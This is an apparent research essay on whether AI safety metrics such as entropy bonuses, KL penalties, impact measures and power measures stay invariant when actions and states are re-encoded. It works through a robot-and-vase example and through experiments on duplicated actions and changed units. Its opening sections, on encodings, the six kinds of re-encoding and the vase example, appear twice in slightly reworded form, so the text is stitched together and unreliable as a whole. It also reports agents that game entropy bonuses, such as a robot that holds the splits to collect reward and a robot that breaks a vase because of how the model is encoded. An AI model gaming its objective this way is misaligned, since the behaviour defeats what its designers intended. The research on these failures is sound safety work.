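# Reparametrization Invariance as a Requirement for Safety Metrics on Actions and States

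## Encodings, re-encodings and the invariance requirement

A quantity is reparametrization invariant if its value does not depend on how someone describes the situation it measures. A table's length is invariant, since 1.5 metres and 150 centimetres are the same length, but the number alone changes with the unit. In AI safety, the question comes up for quantities that researchers compute from a list of the actions an agent can take and a list of the states its surroundings can be in.

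An entropy bonus rewards an agent for spreading its choices over many actions, and a KL penalty reduces its reward when it departs from the behaviour of a trusted system. Relative reachability and attainable utility measure side effects. The first tracks which states an agent can still reach after acting, and the second tracks how well it could still pursue goals other than its own. POWER and empowerment measure how much an agent could achieve or control from its current state. Designers add these quantities to a reward, subtract them from it, or compare them with a limit.

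A modeller has to list an agent's possible actions and states, and there is rarely only one way to do it. One engineer modelling a kitchen robot might list "open the drawer" as a single action, while another lists opening it with the left arm and opening it with the right as two actions. Whether the agent's design settles such choices is in dispute, but the modeller certainly faces them. If a safety metric gives different answers for the two models, and the robot trains on the metric, then the robot's behaviour around the drawer depends on a modelling choice that nobody made with safety in mind.

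These metrics are appealing because they seem to need little knowledge of human values. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that AI systems should preserve the power of the people around them, and they measure that power from what a robot can infer from its "state and action sets and transition kernels" (a transition kernel gives the chances of each next state). They call this information structural rather than semantic. But a metric based only on structure also depends on the structure's accidental features, and Heitzig and Potham encountered this difficulty. When choosing a formula for a person's capability to attain a goal, they considered axioms about refining the model but left them out because the notation would have become too complicated. In a footnote to an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics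 of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they warn against equating each goal with a single state, partly because such goals "would not behave well under world model refinements". The literature contains scattered remarks like these but very little on the question as a whole, so most conclusions about it have to come from calculating with the published definitions.

### The model behind the metrics

Nearly all the metrics are defined on a Markov decision process (MDP). *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) gives its five standard parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that assigns a number to taking an action in a state, transition probabilities for the next state given the present state and action, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The process is called "Markov" because the transition probabilities depend only on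 the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Given a policy and a starting state, the model determines the expected total of discounted rewards, which is the value of that state under that policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever has value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. A policy is optimal if the value of every state under it is at least as high as under any other policy. The true reward reflects what people want. Safety metrics exist because the reward a designer writes down may fall short of the true reward.

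KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two probability distributions p and q over the same list:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂( p(x) / q(x) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q is the average, under p, of the logarithm of p's probability divided by q's. It is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. Heitzig and Potham use it in this form, in bits, in an appendix that compares their metric with empowerment. Suppose a reference policy, which the designer trusts and wants the trained policy to stay close to, turns left and right equally often, while the trained policy turns left nine times in ten. The divergence of the trained policy from the reference is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.74 bits, so the order matters. The encoding can affect the divergence because it determines the list of entries over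 which the sum runs.

An encoding is the choice of which actions and states a model lists, and in what coordinates or units. A re-encoding changes the encoding without changing the real situation, so the rewards and transition probabilities must be updated to match. If a modeller swaps the names of two rooms but leaves each reward attached to the same name, the rewards move to different rooms and the model describes a different situation.

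### Six kinds of re-encoding

Relabelling is the mildest re-encoding. If a building manager renumbers the floors so that the ground floor is 1 instead of 0, the lift still goes to the same places. Work on power-seeking already treats relabelling as something that should not matter. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that Turner and colleagues, who developed POWER, compare the futures open to an agent from two states. They count one state as having at least as many options as another if some renaming of states turns the second state's futures into a subset of the first's.

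Continuous actions or states can be re-encoded by a smooth change of coordinates or units. A steering angle can be given in degrees or radians, which differ by a fixed factor. A shower setting can be described by the angle of the lever or the temperature of the water, and the conversion between them is nonlinear. Such changes preserve probabilities but not probability densities, because a density is a probability per unit. For example, an angle distributed uniformly over a quarter turn has a density of 0.011 per degree, or 0.64 per radian.

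Duplicate actions are actions that are listed separately but have the same effects, like two mute buttons on a television remote. The second button doesn't let the user do anything new. But if someone presses buttons at random on a remote with volume up, volume down and mute, adding a second mute button raises the chance of pressing mute from a third to a half.

State splitting replaces one state with several that differ only in a detail irrelevant to the true reward. For example, a library's lending system needs to record whether a book is on the shelf. If a clerk also enters the colour of the cover, "on the shelf" becomes "red and on the shelf" and "blue and on the shelf". In a physically detailed model, nearly all the differences between two states of a room are irrelevant details of this kind, such as heat, draughts and the positions of air molecules.

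An action logger is an addition to the state that records all past actions and affects nothing else. The paper roll on an old adding machine is an example. The total is 12 whether the clerk enters 5 and then 7 or 7 and then 5, but the roll records the order. With two actions to choose from, there are 1,024 possible logs after ten steps. Because the log only grows, an agent can never return to an earlier state, even by walking out of a room and back in, so a network of states with loops becomes an endlessly branching tree.

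Another kind of re-encoding cuts time into finer steps. If a model of a driver has one decision a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a version with ten decisions a second needs a factor of about 0.999 and about a tenth of the reward at each step for the total discounted rewards to agree. Unlike the other five kinds, this re-encoding adds policies, because a driver who decides ten times a second can change course in the middle of a second. The finer model describes the same situation only if each action has to run for the full ten steps, or if the changes of course make no difference.

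The kinds of re-encoding also overlap. An action logger is a very large state splitting, and some state splittings also add actions. A metric can be invariant under one kind and fail badly under another, so a claim of invariance is incomplete unless it names the class of re-encodings.

### A robot, a vase and three ways to split a state

A small example makes these differences exact. A robot has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. From the start, state S, it can go round the vase and leave it intact (state I), or go through and break it (state B). Once in I, it can leave the vase alone or still break it. Once in B, it stays there, because the vase can't be repaired. The true reward is 1 for each step spent in I and 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, S is worth 9 and I is worth 10 if the robot goes round and then leaves the vase alone, while B is worth 0.

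Now suppose the modeller records how the shards lie, replacing B with k patterns, B₁ to Bₖ. The true reward is 0 in all of them. The patterns could arise in at least three ways.

In the chance split, the shards of the broken vase land at random in one of k patterns. Going through from S, or breaking the vase from I, leads to each pattern with probability 1/k, and the pattern does not change afterwards. The robot has the same actions as before.

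In the chosen split, the robot decides how to break the vase. It has k ways to go through from S and k ways to break the vase from I, and the j-th way from either state always leads to Bⱼ. Each pattern is again permanent.

In the free split, breaking the vase always produces pattern B₁, but the robot can then rearrange the shards. From any pattern it has k actions, and the j-th produces pattern Bⱼ. The robot can keep rearranging the shards indefinitely, but it can never mend the vase.

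The MDP homomorphism, which *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) credits to Ravindran and Barto, provides a test of whether these three models describe the same situation as the three-state one, as far as the true reward goes. A homomorphism maps each state of a detailed model to a state of a smaller one, and each action to an action of the smaller model, with an action mapping that can differ from state to state. Rewards must match, and for any state and action in the detailed model, the probability of landing in a merged group of states must equal the probability, in the smaller model, of landing in the one state that stands for the group.

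All three models collapse to the original under the map that sends every Bⱼ to B and leaves S and I unchanged. Rewards match because every pattern has reward 0. In the chance split, breaking the vase lands in the group with probability k × 1/k = 1, as in the original. In the chosen split, each of the k ways of breaking the vase lands in the group with probability 1, so all k map to the single action "break", and the k ways of going through map to "through". In the free split, the k rearranging actions all keep the robot inside the group with probability 1, so they map to doing nothing in B.

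The chosen split and the free split required merging actions as well as states. While the patterns are listed as separate states, breaking the vase in the first way and breaking it in the second way are not duplicate actions, because they lead to different states. Once the patterns are merged, both actions lead to the same state and become duplicates. Which actions count as duplicates therefore depends on the list of states, and a modeller who cleans up only the states or only the actions can miss duplicates.

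Passing the test guarantees that an optimal policy for the smaller model lifts to an optimal policy for the detailed one, and that the values of all policies carry over, as *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) explains. In the vase example, every pattern is worth 0, I is still worth 10 and S is still worth 9, whatever k is, so a robot that maximised the true reward would go round the vase in all four models. If a robot with a safety metric added to its reward goes round the vase in one model and through it in another, the metric caused the difference. This seems to me the best reason to want invariance, and it does not depend on a general principle that descriptions never matter.

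## Encodings, re-encodings and the invariance requirement

A quantity is reparametrization invariant if its value does not depend on how we describe the situation it measures. The length of a table is invariant, since 1.5 metres and 150 centimetres are the same length, but the number alone, 1.5 or 150, depends on the unit. In AI safety, the question of invariance comes up for quantities that researchers compute from a list of the actions an agent can take and a list of the states its surroundings can be in.

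Designers add many such quantities to a reward, subtract them from it, or compare them with a limit. An entropy bonus rewards an agent for spreading its choices over many actions, and a KL penalty discourages it from departing from the behaviour of a trusted system. Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure side effects, the first by which states the agent can still reach after acting and the second by how well it could still pursue goals other than its own. POWER measures how much an agent could achieve from its current state, and empowerment measures how much it could control.

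A modeller has to list the agent's actions and states, and there is usually more than one way to do it. One engineer modelling a kitchen robot might list "open the drawer" as a single action, while another lists opening it with the left arm and opening it with the right as two. Whether the agent's design settles such choices is in dispute, but the modeller certainly faces them. If a safety metric gives different values for the two models and the robot is trained on that metric, the robot's behaviour around the drawer depends on a modelling choice that nobody made with safety in mind.

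These metrics are appealing because they seem to need little knowledge of human values. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that AI systems should preserve the power of the people around them. They measure that power from what a robot can infer from its "state and action sets and transition kernels" (a transition kernel gives the chances of each next state), and they call this information structural rather than semantic. But a metric that draws only on structure also depends on the accidental features of that structure, and Heitzig and Potham ran into this difficulty. When choosing a formula for a person's capability to attain a goal, they considered axioms about refining the model but left them out because the notation would have become too complicated. In a footnote to an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable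 Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they warn against equating each goal with a single state, partly because such goals "would not behave well under world model refinements". The literature contains scattered remarks like these but very little on the question as a whole, so most of what one can say about it has to come from calculating with the published definitions.

### The model behind the metrics

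Nearly all the metrics are defined on a Markov decision process (MDP). *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) gives the standard list of its five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that assigns a number to taking an action in a state, transition probabilities for the next state given the present state and action, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The process is called "Markov" because the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

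A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Given a policy and a starting state, the model determines the expected total of discounted rewards, which is the value of that state under that policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. The true reward reflects what people want. The reward a designer writes down may not match it, and safety metrics are meant to limit the damage when it doesn't.

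KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two probability distributions p and q over the same list:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂( p(x) / q(x) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q is the average, under p, of the logarithm of p/q. It is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. Heitzig and Potham use it in this form, in bits, in an appendix that compares their metric with empowerment. Suppose a reference policy, meaning a trusted policy that the designer wants the trained one to stay close to, turns left and right equally often, and the trained policy turns left nine times in ten. The divergence of the trained policy from the reference is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.74 bits, so the order matters. The sum runs over entries in a list, and the encoding determines what those entries are.

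An encoding is the choice of which actions and states a model lists, and in what coordinates or units. A re-encoding changes this choice without changing the real situation, so the rewards and transition probabilities must be updated to match. If a modeller swaps the names of two rooms but leaves each reward attached to the same name, the rewards move to different rooms and the model describes a different situation.

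### Six kinds of re-encoding

Relabelling is the mildest kind of re-encoding. If a building manager renumbers the floors so that the ground floor is 1 instead of 0, the lift still goes to the same places. Work on power-seeking already assumes that relabelling should not matter. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes how Turner and colleagues, who developed POWER, compare the futures open to an agent from two states. They count the first state as having at least as many options as the second if some renaming of states turns the second state's futures into a subset of the first's.

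Actions or states that vary continuously can be re-encoded by a smooth change of coordinates or units. A driver can give a steering angle in degrees or radians. A bather can describe a shower's setting by the angle of the lever or the temperature of the water, and the conversion between these is nonlinear. Such a change preserves probabilities but not probability densities, because a density is a probability per unit. For example, an angle distributed uniformly over a quarter turn has a density of 0.011 per degree, or 0.64 per radian.

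Duplicate actions are actions that are listed separately but have the same effects, like two mute buttons on a television remote. If a remote has buttons for volume up, volume down and mute, adding a second mute button doesn't let the user do anything new, but it raises the chance of picking mute at random from one third to one half.

State splitting replaces one state with several that differ only in a detail irrelevant to the true reward. Suppose a library's lending system has to record whether a book is on the shelf. If a clerk also enters the colour of the cover, "on the shelf" becomes "red and on the shelf" and "blue and on the shelf". In a physically detailed model, nearly all the differences between two states of a room are irrelevant details of this kind, such as heat, draughts and the positions of air molecules.

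An action logger is an addition to the state that records all past actions and affects nothing else. The paper roll on an old adding machine is an example. The total is 12 whether the clerk keys in 5 and then 7 or 7 and then 5, but the roll differs. If an agent has two actions to choose from at each step, there are 1,024 possible logs after ten steps. Because the log only grows, an agent that walks out of a room and back in never returns to an earlier state. Adding a logger therefore turns a network of states with loops into a tree that branches forever.

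Making a model's time steps finer requires rescaling its discount factor and rewards. If a model of a driver has one decision a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a version with ten decisions a second needs a discount factor of about 0.999 and about a tenth of the reward at each step to give the same totals. The finer model also contains policies that the coarser one left out, because a driver who decides ten times a second can change course in the middle of a second. It describes the same situation only if each action has to run for the full ten steps, or if the changes of course make no difference.

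These kinds of re-encoding overlap. An action logger is a very large state splitting, and some state splittings also add actions. A metric can be invariant under one kind and fail badly under another, so a claim of invariance is incomplete unless it names the class of re-encodings.

### A robot, a vase and three ways to split a state

These differences can be made exact with the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. From the starting state S, it can go round the vase, which leaves it intact (state I), or go through it, which breaks it (state B). In I, the robot can leave the vase alone or still break it. B is permanent, whatever the robot does there. Let the true reward be 1 for every step spent in I and 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, I is worth 10 if the robot leaves the vase alone, S is worth 9 if it goes round and then leaves the vase alone,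 and B is worth 0.

Now suppose the modeller records how the shards lie and replaces B with k patterns, B₁ to Bₖ. The true reward is 0 in all of them. The patterns could arise in at least three ways.

In the chance split, going through from S or breaking the vase from I scatters the shards into one of k patterns, each with probability 1/k, and the pattern does not change afterwards. The robot has the same actions as before.

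In the chosen split, the robot decides how to break the vase. It has k ways of going through from S and k ways of breaking the vase from I, and the j-th way always leads to Bⱼ. Each pattern is again permanent.

In the free split, breaking the vase always produces pattern B₁, but the robot can then rearrange the shards. From any pattern it has k actions, and the j-th leads to Bⱼ. The robot can keep rearranging the shards indefinitely, but it can never mend the vase.

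An MDP homomorphism can test whether these models describe the same situation as the three-state one, as far as the true reward goes. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) credits the concept to Ravindran and Barto. A homomorphism maps each state of a detailed model to a state of a smaller one and, separately for each state, maps each action to an action of the smaller model. Rewards must match, and for any state and action in the detailed model, the probability of reaching a group of merged states must equal the probability, in the smaller model, of reaching the state that represents the group.

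All three models reduce to the original under the map that sends every Bⱼ to B and leaves S and I unchanged. Rewards match because every pattern has reward 0. In the chance split, the probability of landing in the group after breaking the vase is k times 1/k, which is 1, as in the original. In the chosen split, each of the k ways of breaking the vase lands in the group with probability 1, so all k map to the single action "break", and the k ways of going through map to "through". In the free split, the k rearranging actions all keep the robot inside the group with probability 1, so they map to doing nothing in B.

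The chosen split and the free split collapse only if the modeller merges actions as well as states. While the model lists the two patterns as separate states, breaking the vase in pattern 1 and breaking it in pattern 2 are not duplicate actions, because they lead to different states. They become duplicates once the modeller merges the patterns. Whether actions are duplicates therefore depends on the list of states, so a modeller who removes duplicates only from the action list will miss these.

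Passing the test guarantees that an optimal policy for the smaller model lifts to an optimal policy for the detailed one, as *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) explains, and that the values of other policies carry over too. In the vase example, every pattern is worth 0, I is still worth 10 and S is still worth 9, whatever k is, so a robot that maximised the true reward would go round the vase in all four models. If adding a safety metric to the true reward makes the robot go round in one model and through in another, the metric caused the difference. This is probably the best reason to want invariance, and it does not depend on a general principle that descriptions never matter.

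### Which re-encodings a metric should survive

Researchers drawing up requirements for impact measures, such as relative reachability and attainable utility, wanted a measure to give roughly the same value however an agent represents the world, so long as the agent does the same things with the same effects. This requirement needs some restriction on which representations are allowed. If the vase room is represented as a single state, every policy leaves the robot in that state, so a measure of change is zero. A measure with equal values in all representations would then have to be zero in the detailed models too, whether or not the vase is broken. The same problem arises with actions. If the action list is cut to one entry, every policy gives that entry probability 1, so the KL divergence from any reference policy is log 1, which is zero.

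Victoria Krakovna, one of the researchers behind relative reachability, proposed a way around this in an online discussion of impact measures around 2019. The scheme starts with microstates, which are complete physical descriptions of the world. The agent receives observations of them, such as pixels, and a state representation sorts the observations into groups. The impact measure uses only the groups. A representation is compatible with the true reward if it puts any two microstates with different true rewards in different groups. A measure is representation-invariant if it has the same values in every compatible representation. In the vase room, the original model and all three splits are compatible. The single-state model is not, because it groups I, which has reward 1, with B, which has reward 0.

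The vase room also exposes a gap in the definition. S and B both have reward 0, so the definition, read literally, allows a modeller to merge them. But going round leads from S to I, while nothing leads from B to I, so no single transition probability is right for the merged state. A robot planning with it could not tell whether there was still a vase to save. A re-encoding is harmless only if it preserves the dynamics and every distinction that matters to the true reward. The homomorphism test checks for both. Krakovna's definition also covers only states, so duplicate actions, units and time steps need separate requirements.

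Using the true reward to decide which representations are compatible requires knowing which distinctions people care about, and these metrics were attractive partly because they could do without such knowledge. In the same online discussion, Krakovna wrote that filtering out irrelevant factors automatically seems difficult, and that this might make it impossible to design an impact measure that is both useful and truly independent of values. Still, the modeller needs to know much less than the whole reward function. A modeller can be sure that the pattern of the shards is irrelevant without knowing how much the vase matters, and that may be enough to compute the metric on the coarsest representation that respects the true reward.

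### Numbers, rankings and behaviour

Requiring a metric to take equal values under re-encoding is strict, and some violations are harmless. A re-encoding can add the same amount to every policy's score, change the ranking of policies once the designer has combined the metric with the reward, or change which policy is optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024) make a similar distinction between numbers and behaviour in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they study how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. One of their starting points is that two different reward functions can produce the same optimal policy.

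Even a deliberately crude metric produces all three effects in the vase room. The metric is the base-2 logarithm of the number of listed states that could come next from the robot's present state. In the original model, two states can follow I (the vase survives or it does not) and one can follow B, so the metric is 1 bit in I and 0 in B. The table gives the same calculation for the three splits with k = 7, and for one more harmless re-encoding, in which every state also records the result of a coin toss made at each step.

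| Encoding | Metric in I (bits) | Metric in B (bits) | Advantage of I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Original with coin toss | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance split | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Chosen split | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Free split | 1 | 2.81 | −1.81 |

Suppose the designer, hoping to keep the robot's options open, adds the metric to the written reward for the first move, and that going through the vase earns a little extra written reward because it is quicker. The robot goes round if the advantage in I exceeds the extra reward. Recording the coin toss raises both scores by one bit, so it doesn't change what the robot does. With an extra reward of 0.5, the robot goes round in every model except the one with the free split, where it breaks the vase because seven arrangements of shards count as more options than one vase.

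If the extra reward is 2, the robot goes through in the original model but goes round in the chance and chosen splits. The metric ranks I above B in all three, but the robot's behaviour changes because the gap between the scores grows from 1 bit to 3. So when a designer trades a metric off against a reward, re-encoding must preserve the differences between scores as well as their order. If every difference grew by the same factor, the designer could correct for it by reducing the weight on the metric, but only if someone noticed the change. In the chance and chosen splits, the robot also has a bad reason for sparing the vase, which is to keep seven ways for the vase to end up broken.

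A change in the ranking can matter even if the top option stays the same, because training often stops short of the optimum and a robot whose best route is blocked will take its second-best.

Heitzig and Potham's axioms for a person's power include invariance requirements of both strengths. Adding a goal that the person has no chance of attaining must leave the power score unchanged. Discounting all of a person's capabilities by the same factor may change the score, but not which of two situations gives the person more power. Their formula meets this weaker requirement because the discount shifts the score by the same amount in every situation. For example, multiplying every capability by 0.9 lowers the score by 0.30 bits when the parameter governing how much reliability counts is set to 2, the value they favour.

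A pure shift is harmless in a penalty or a bonus, but it can do damage when someone compares the metric with a fixed threshold. For example, a rule might require the robot to stop in any state where the crude metric falls below 2 bits. In the original model, the robot has to stop in I, where the vase is safe behind it. If the model also records the coin toss, the same robot, in the same room and with the same policy, no longer has to stop there. Anyone who reuses a numerical limit in a system with a longer list of states or actions runs this risk, even if the metric would have worked well as a penalty.

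## Entropy bonuses under duplicated actions and changed units

The entropy of a policy in a state measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the listed actions. For a policy π and a state s, it is

H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s),

where the sum runs over the actions a. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A policy that always picks the same action has an entropy of zero. A policy that picks each of N actions equally often has an entropy of ln N, the highest possible value.

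Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus to the agent's reward at each step, equal to α times the entropy of its policy in the current state. The temperature α sets how much the entropy counts. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, built a popular algorithm for robot control on this objective. They wanted better exploration, but also credit entropy with making the trained policy robust. After about two hours of training on flat ground, their four-legged robot could also walk on slopes, push through wooden blocks and step down stairs.

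An entropy bonus is a KL penalty in another form. If U is the uniform policy, which gives each of N actions probability 1/N, then

KL(π‖U) = Σ π(a|s) ln( N π(a|s) ) = ln N − H(π).

Adding αH(π) to the reward is the same as subtracting α KL(π‖U) and adding the constant α ln N, where U is the uniform policy over the N listed actions. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) lists the two side by side, and both give the same optimal policy, in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α). Here Q is the value of taking that action and then continuing optimally. An entropy bonus therefore holds the agent close to a reference policy, as a KL penalty towards a chosen reference does, but the action list determines what that reference is.

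The term α ln N is constant only if every state has the same number of actions. Mohammadpour and colleagues give an example in which one action ends the episode at once and another leads to a second state, where each of n actions ends it. Both routes earn the same reward. With an entropy bonus and no discounting, the optimal policy takes the direct route with probability 1/(n+1) at any temperature, so with nine actions in the second state, the agent takes the detour nine times in ten. With a KL penalty towards the uniform policy in each state, it would take the detour half the time. The same thing happened in a drug-design task, where an agent assembling molecules from fragments drifted towards states with many available actions. Dividing the temperature in each state by the logarithm of the number of actions removed the drift.

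### Thirty-five ways to go right

Suppose an agent on a grid can move up, left, down or right, and the modeller lists "right" n times. The policy with the highest entropy gives each of the n+3 listed actions the same probability, so the agent moves right with probability n/(n+3). This probability is 25% when "right" is listed once and 92% when it is listed 35 times.

Suppose an agent maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus with temperature α, and its action list contains n copies of Right. If it goes right with probability p and divides this evenly among the copies, its entropy is the entropy of the four-way choice plus p ln n. An even split is always best because the copies do the same thing. The agent therefore behaves exactly as if Right were listed once and earned an extra reward of α ln n each time. At a temperature of 0.1, 35 copies add 0.36 to the reward each time the agent goes right.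 The temperature correction for unequal lists doesn't help, because actions of equal value get equal probability at any temperature.

Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, ran this experiment in a world of four rooms. The agent started in the bottom right corner and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the top left corner within 100 steps. As they added copies of Right, soft actor-critic stopped reaching the goal and stayed near the start, while a version corrected for redundant actions still reached it. The duplicates change the best policy under the entropy objective, but they also make the goal hard to find. With 35 copies, an agent choosing actions at random goes left fewer than three times in 100 steps on average. The experiment doesn't separate these two possible causes of the failure.

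Their results on standard benchmarks were mixed. For several Atari games, they replaced the action list with all sequences of two actions, which turned 4 actions into 16 or 6 into 36. Correcting for redundancy helped by amounts that varied widely between games. These agents had no entropy bonus but explored by sometimes picking an entry at random, which depends on the list in the same way. In simulated robot control, the correction clearly helped when the robot earned no reward until it had covered a minimum distance, but made little difference when reward was continuous. A frequent reward can outweigh this distortion, so an engineer might not notice it on an easy task.

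*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) measured how many redundant actions there are in ProcGen, a widely used benchmark of video games with randomly generated levels. Every game lists the same 15 actions. Keshari sampled 400 states per game, tried every action from a copy of each state, and compared the screen and the reward over that step and the next four. Only 4 of the 15 actions were distinct in the game fruitbot, and 11 in starpilot. In the eight games studied, between 32% and 66% of the trained policies' entropy came from choices among actions with identical effects. In fruitbot, merging these actions state by state reduced the entropy from 2.08 nats to 0.70.

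Duplicated actions make high entropy an unreliable sign that an agent hasn't settled on a policy. In the game miner, the policy had 77% of the maximum possible entropy but scored about five times as much as random play on new levels. Keshari also checked whether duplicates explain why the miner agent did worse than random play when it always took its most probable action. An action with several copies might not be chosen because its probability is split among them. But summing the copies' probabilities before choosing didn't raise the score significantly in any of the eight games, so duplicates are probably not the main cause. The random player picks uniformly from the 15 entries in the action list, so its score depends on the list too.

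### Degrees, radians and the end of an episode

If an action is continuous, like a steering angle, an integral over the probability density p replaces the sum:

h(A) = −∫ p(a) ln p(a) da.

This is the differential entropy of the action A. For a uniform distribution over an interval of width W, it is ln W, which is negative if W is less than 1.

Suppose an engineer re-encodes the action as y = g(a), where g is smooth and one-to-one. The probability of any small interval stays the same, so the new density is p(a)/|g′(a)|. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging gives

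h(Y) = h(A) + E[ ln |g′(a)| ].

The added term is the expected log-Jacobian, the average logarithm of the factor by which the re-encoding stretches the scale at each point. Going from degrees to radians multiplies every angle by 0.01745, so the differential entropy falls by 4.05 nats, from 4.50 to 0.45 for a uniform distribution over a quarter turn. Mohammadpour and colleagues argue that changing the units of a robot's acceleration from metres per second squared to feet per minute squared should not change its optimal policy, but that conversion raises the entropy by 9.38 nats for each dimension of the action.

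A linear change of units shifts the entropy by the same amount in every state and for every policy. Like the coin toss in the vase room, it does not change the optimal policy if all policies run for the same number of steps.

But if the agent can end the episode, adding a constant to the reward at each step rewards or penalizes continuing. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) shows this with a chain of five positions. The agent loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the far end, where the episode stops. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and any number from 0.8 upwards moves it towards the end. A uniform policy has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At a temperature of 0.2, this adds 0.14 per step, so the agent gains a net 0.09 for every step it delays finishing. With the temperature fixed at 0.2, soft actor-critic hardly ever reached the end.

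If the same agent expresses its action as a number between −0.1 and 0.1, with the threshold scaled to match, the uniform policy's entropy becomes ln 0.2, or −1.61 nats. The agent's net reward per step falls from 0.09 to −0.37, so the change of units alone gives it a reason to leave rather than stay. Yu and colleagues note that agents with a small action range tend to end episodes early. With a larger range, a two-legged robot they trained did the splits and stayed there, collecting entropy bonuses without walking. They propose either subtracting the bonus's running average or leaving entropy out when estimating how good a state is. Subtracting the average would also cancel the shift from a change of units.

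### Target entropy

A good temperature is hard to guess, so Haarnoja and colleagues let the algorithm adjust it until the policy's average entropy reaches a target. They set the target to minus the number of action dimensions, so a simulated robot with six controls gets a target of −6 nats. Changing the units shifts the policy's entropy but not the target, so this rule depends on the units even if episodes never end.

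For a single control, the target entropy is −1 nat, the entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval of width 0.37. If a car's steering covers a quarter turn and the engineer works in degrees, the policy has to be as random as a uniform choice over 0.37 degrees, or 0.4% of the range. In radians, the same target requires as much randomness as a uniform choice over 21 degrees, or 23% of the range, which makes the car weave.

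In some units, no policy can meet the entropy target. Mohammadpour and colleagues consider an action between −0.005 and 0.005, where even the uniform policy has an entropy of only ln 0.01, or about −4.6 nats. The temperature then rises without limit, and the agent eventually ignores its reward. When they shrank the action range in a standard set of control tasks, this happened and the agents failed to learn.

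They propose setting the target entropy a fixed fraction of the way from the entropy of a nearly deterministic policy to that of the uniform policy. In their experiments, the fraction is about 0.77, and the nearly deterministic policy is uniform over a width of 0.001. For the car, this rule requires a spread of about 7% of the range in degrees and 18% in radians. These are much closer but still not equal. The rule is invariant under linear rescaling only if the engineer also converts the width of 0.001.

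Duplicates also weaken an entropy target. An agent with four distinct moves can reach at most 1.39 nats of entropy. If Right appears 35 times, an agent that always goes right can reach 3.56 nats by choosing uniformly among the copies, so it can satisfy any target meant for four moves without varying its behaviour.

### Nonlinear changes

A nonlinear change of coordinates stretches some actions more than others, so the expected log-Jacobian depends on which actions the policy prefers, and the optimal policy itself can change. Soft actor-critic already contains such a change. The algorithm draws a number u from a bell curve, which has no limits, and squashes it into the range from −1 to 1 with the function a = tanh(u). The slope of this function is 1 − a², so

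h(A) = h(U) + E[ ln(1 − a²) ],

where U is now the unsquashed number. Haarnoja and colleagues include this term, which means that they measure entropy in a.

If an engineer measured entropy in u instead, each action would in effect earn an extra reward of −α ln(1 − a²), which is zero at the centre and grows without limit towards the ends. At a = 0.99, this has the same effect as listing the action 50 times. The most random behaviour also depends on the coordinate. Entropy in a is highest for a uniform choice across the range, while entropy in u has no maximum, since a wider bell curve always has more entropy. A very wide bell curve in u puts nearly all of its probability close to the two ends of a's range. With a standard deviation of 5, the squashed action lies beyond ±0.99 about 60% of the time. If the action is a car's pedal position, maximising entropy in u means alternating between full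 throttle and full braking.

### Entropy as a cautious default

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) presents a serious argument for treating high entropy as a form of caution. The paper defines an action as viable if the agent can take it and still avoid failure forever. A policy that never risks failure can choose only among viable actions, so its entropy in a state is at most the logarithm of the number of viable actions there. An agent that maximises entropy under this constraint will tend to avoid states with few viable actions, such as the edge of a cliff. In the paper's grid world, higher temperatures moved the agent's most likely path further from the cliff. In simulations of a pendulum and a hopping robot, policies trained at higher temperatures withstood more noise in their actions.

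The size of this effect depends on the action list. With four moves, an agent in the open can have up to ln 4 nats of entropy, and an agent beside the cliff, where Down is fatal, can have up to ln 3, a difference of 0.29. With three copies of Down in the list, the difference grows to ln 6 − ln 3, or 0.69. With three copies of Up instead, it shrinks to ln 6 − ln 5, or 0.18. Duplicating Down therefore makes the cliff repel the agent more than twice as strongly, and duplicating Up makes it repel the agent about a third less strongly, though the cliff and the possible moves are the same.

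Massiani and colleagues also replace the strict constraint with a penalty for failure, and find that a high enough temperature α overcomes any fixed penalty. Duplicating a fatal step weakens the penalty too. If the list contains n copies, the penalty has to lower the step's value by a further α ln n to keep the step as rare as it would be with one copy.

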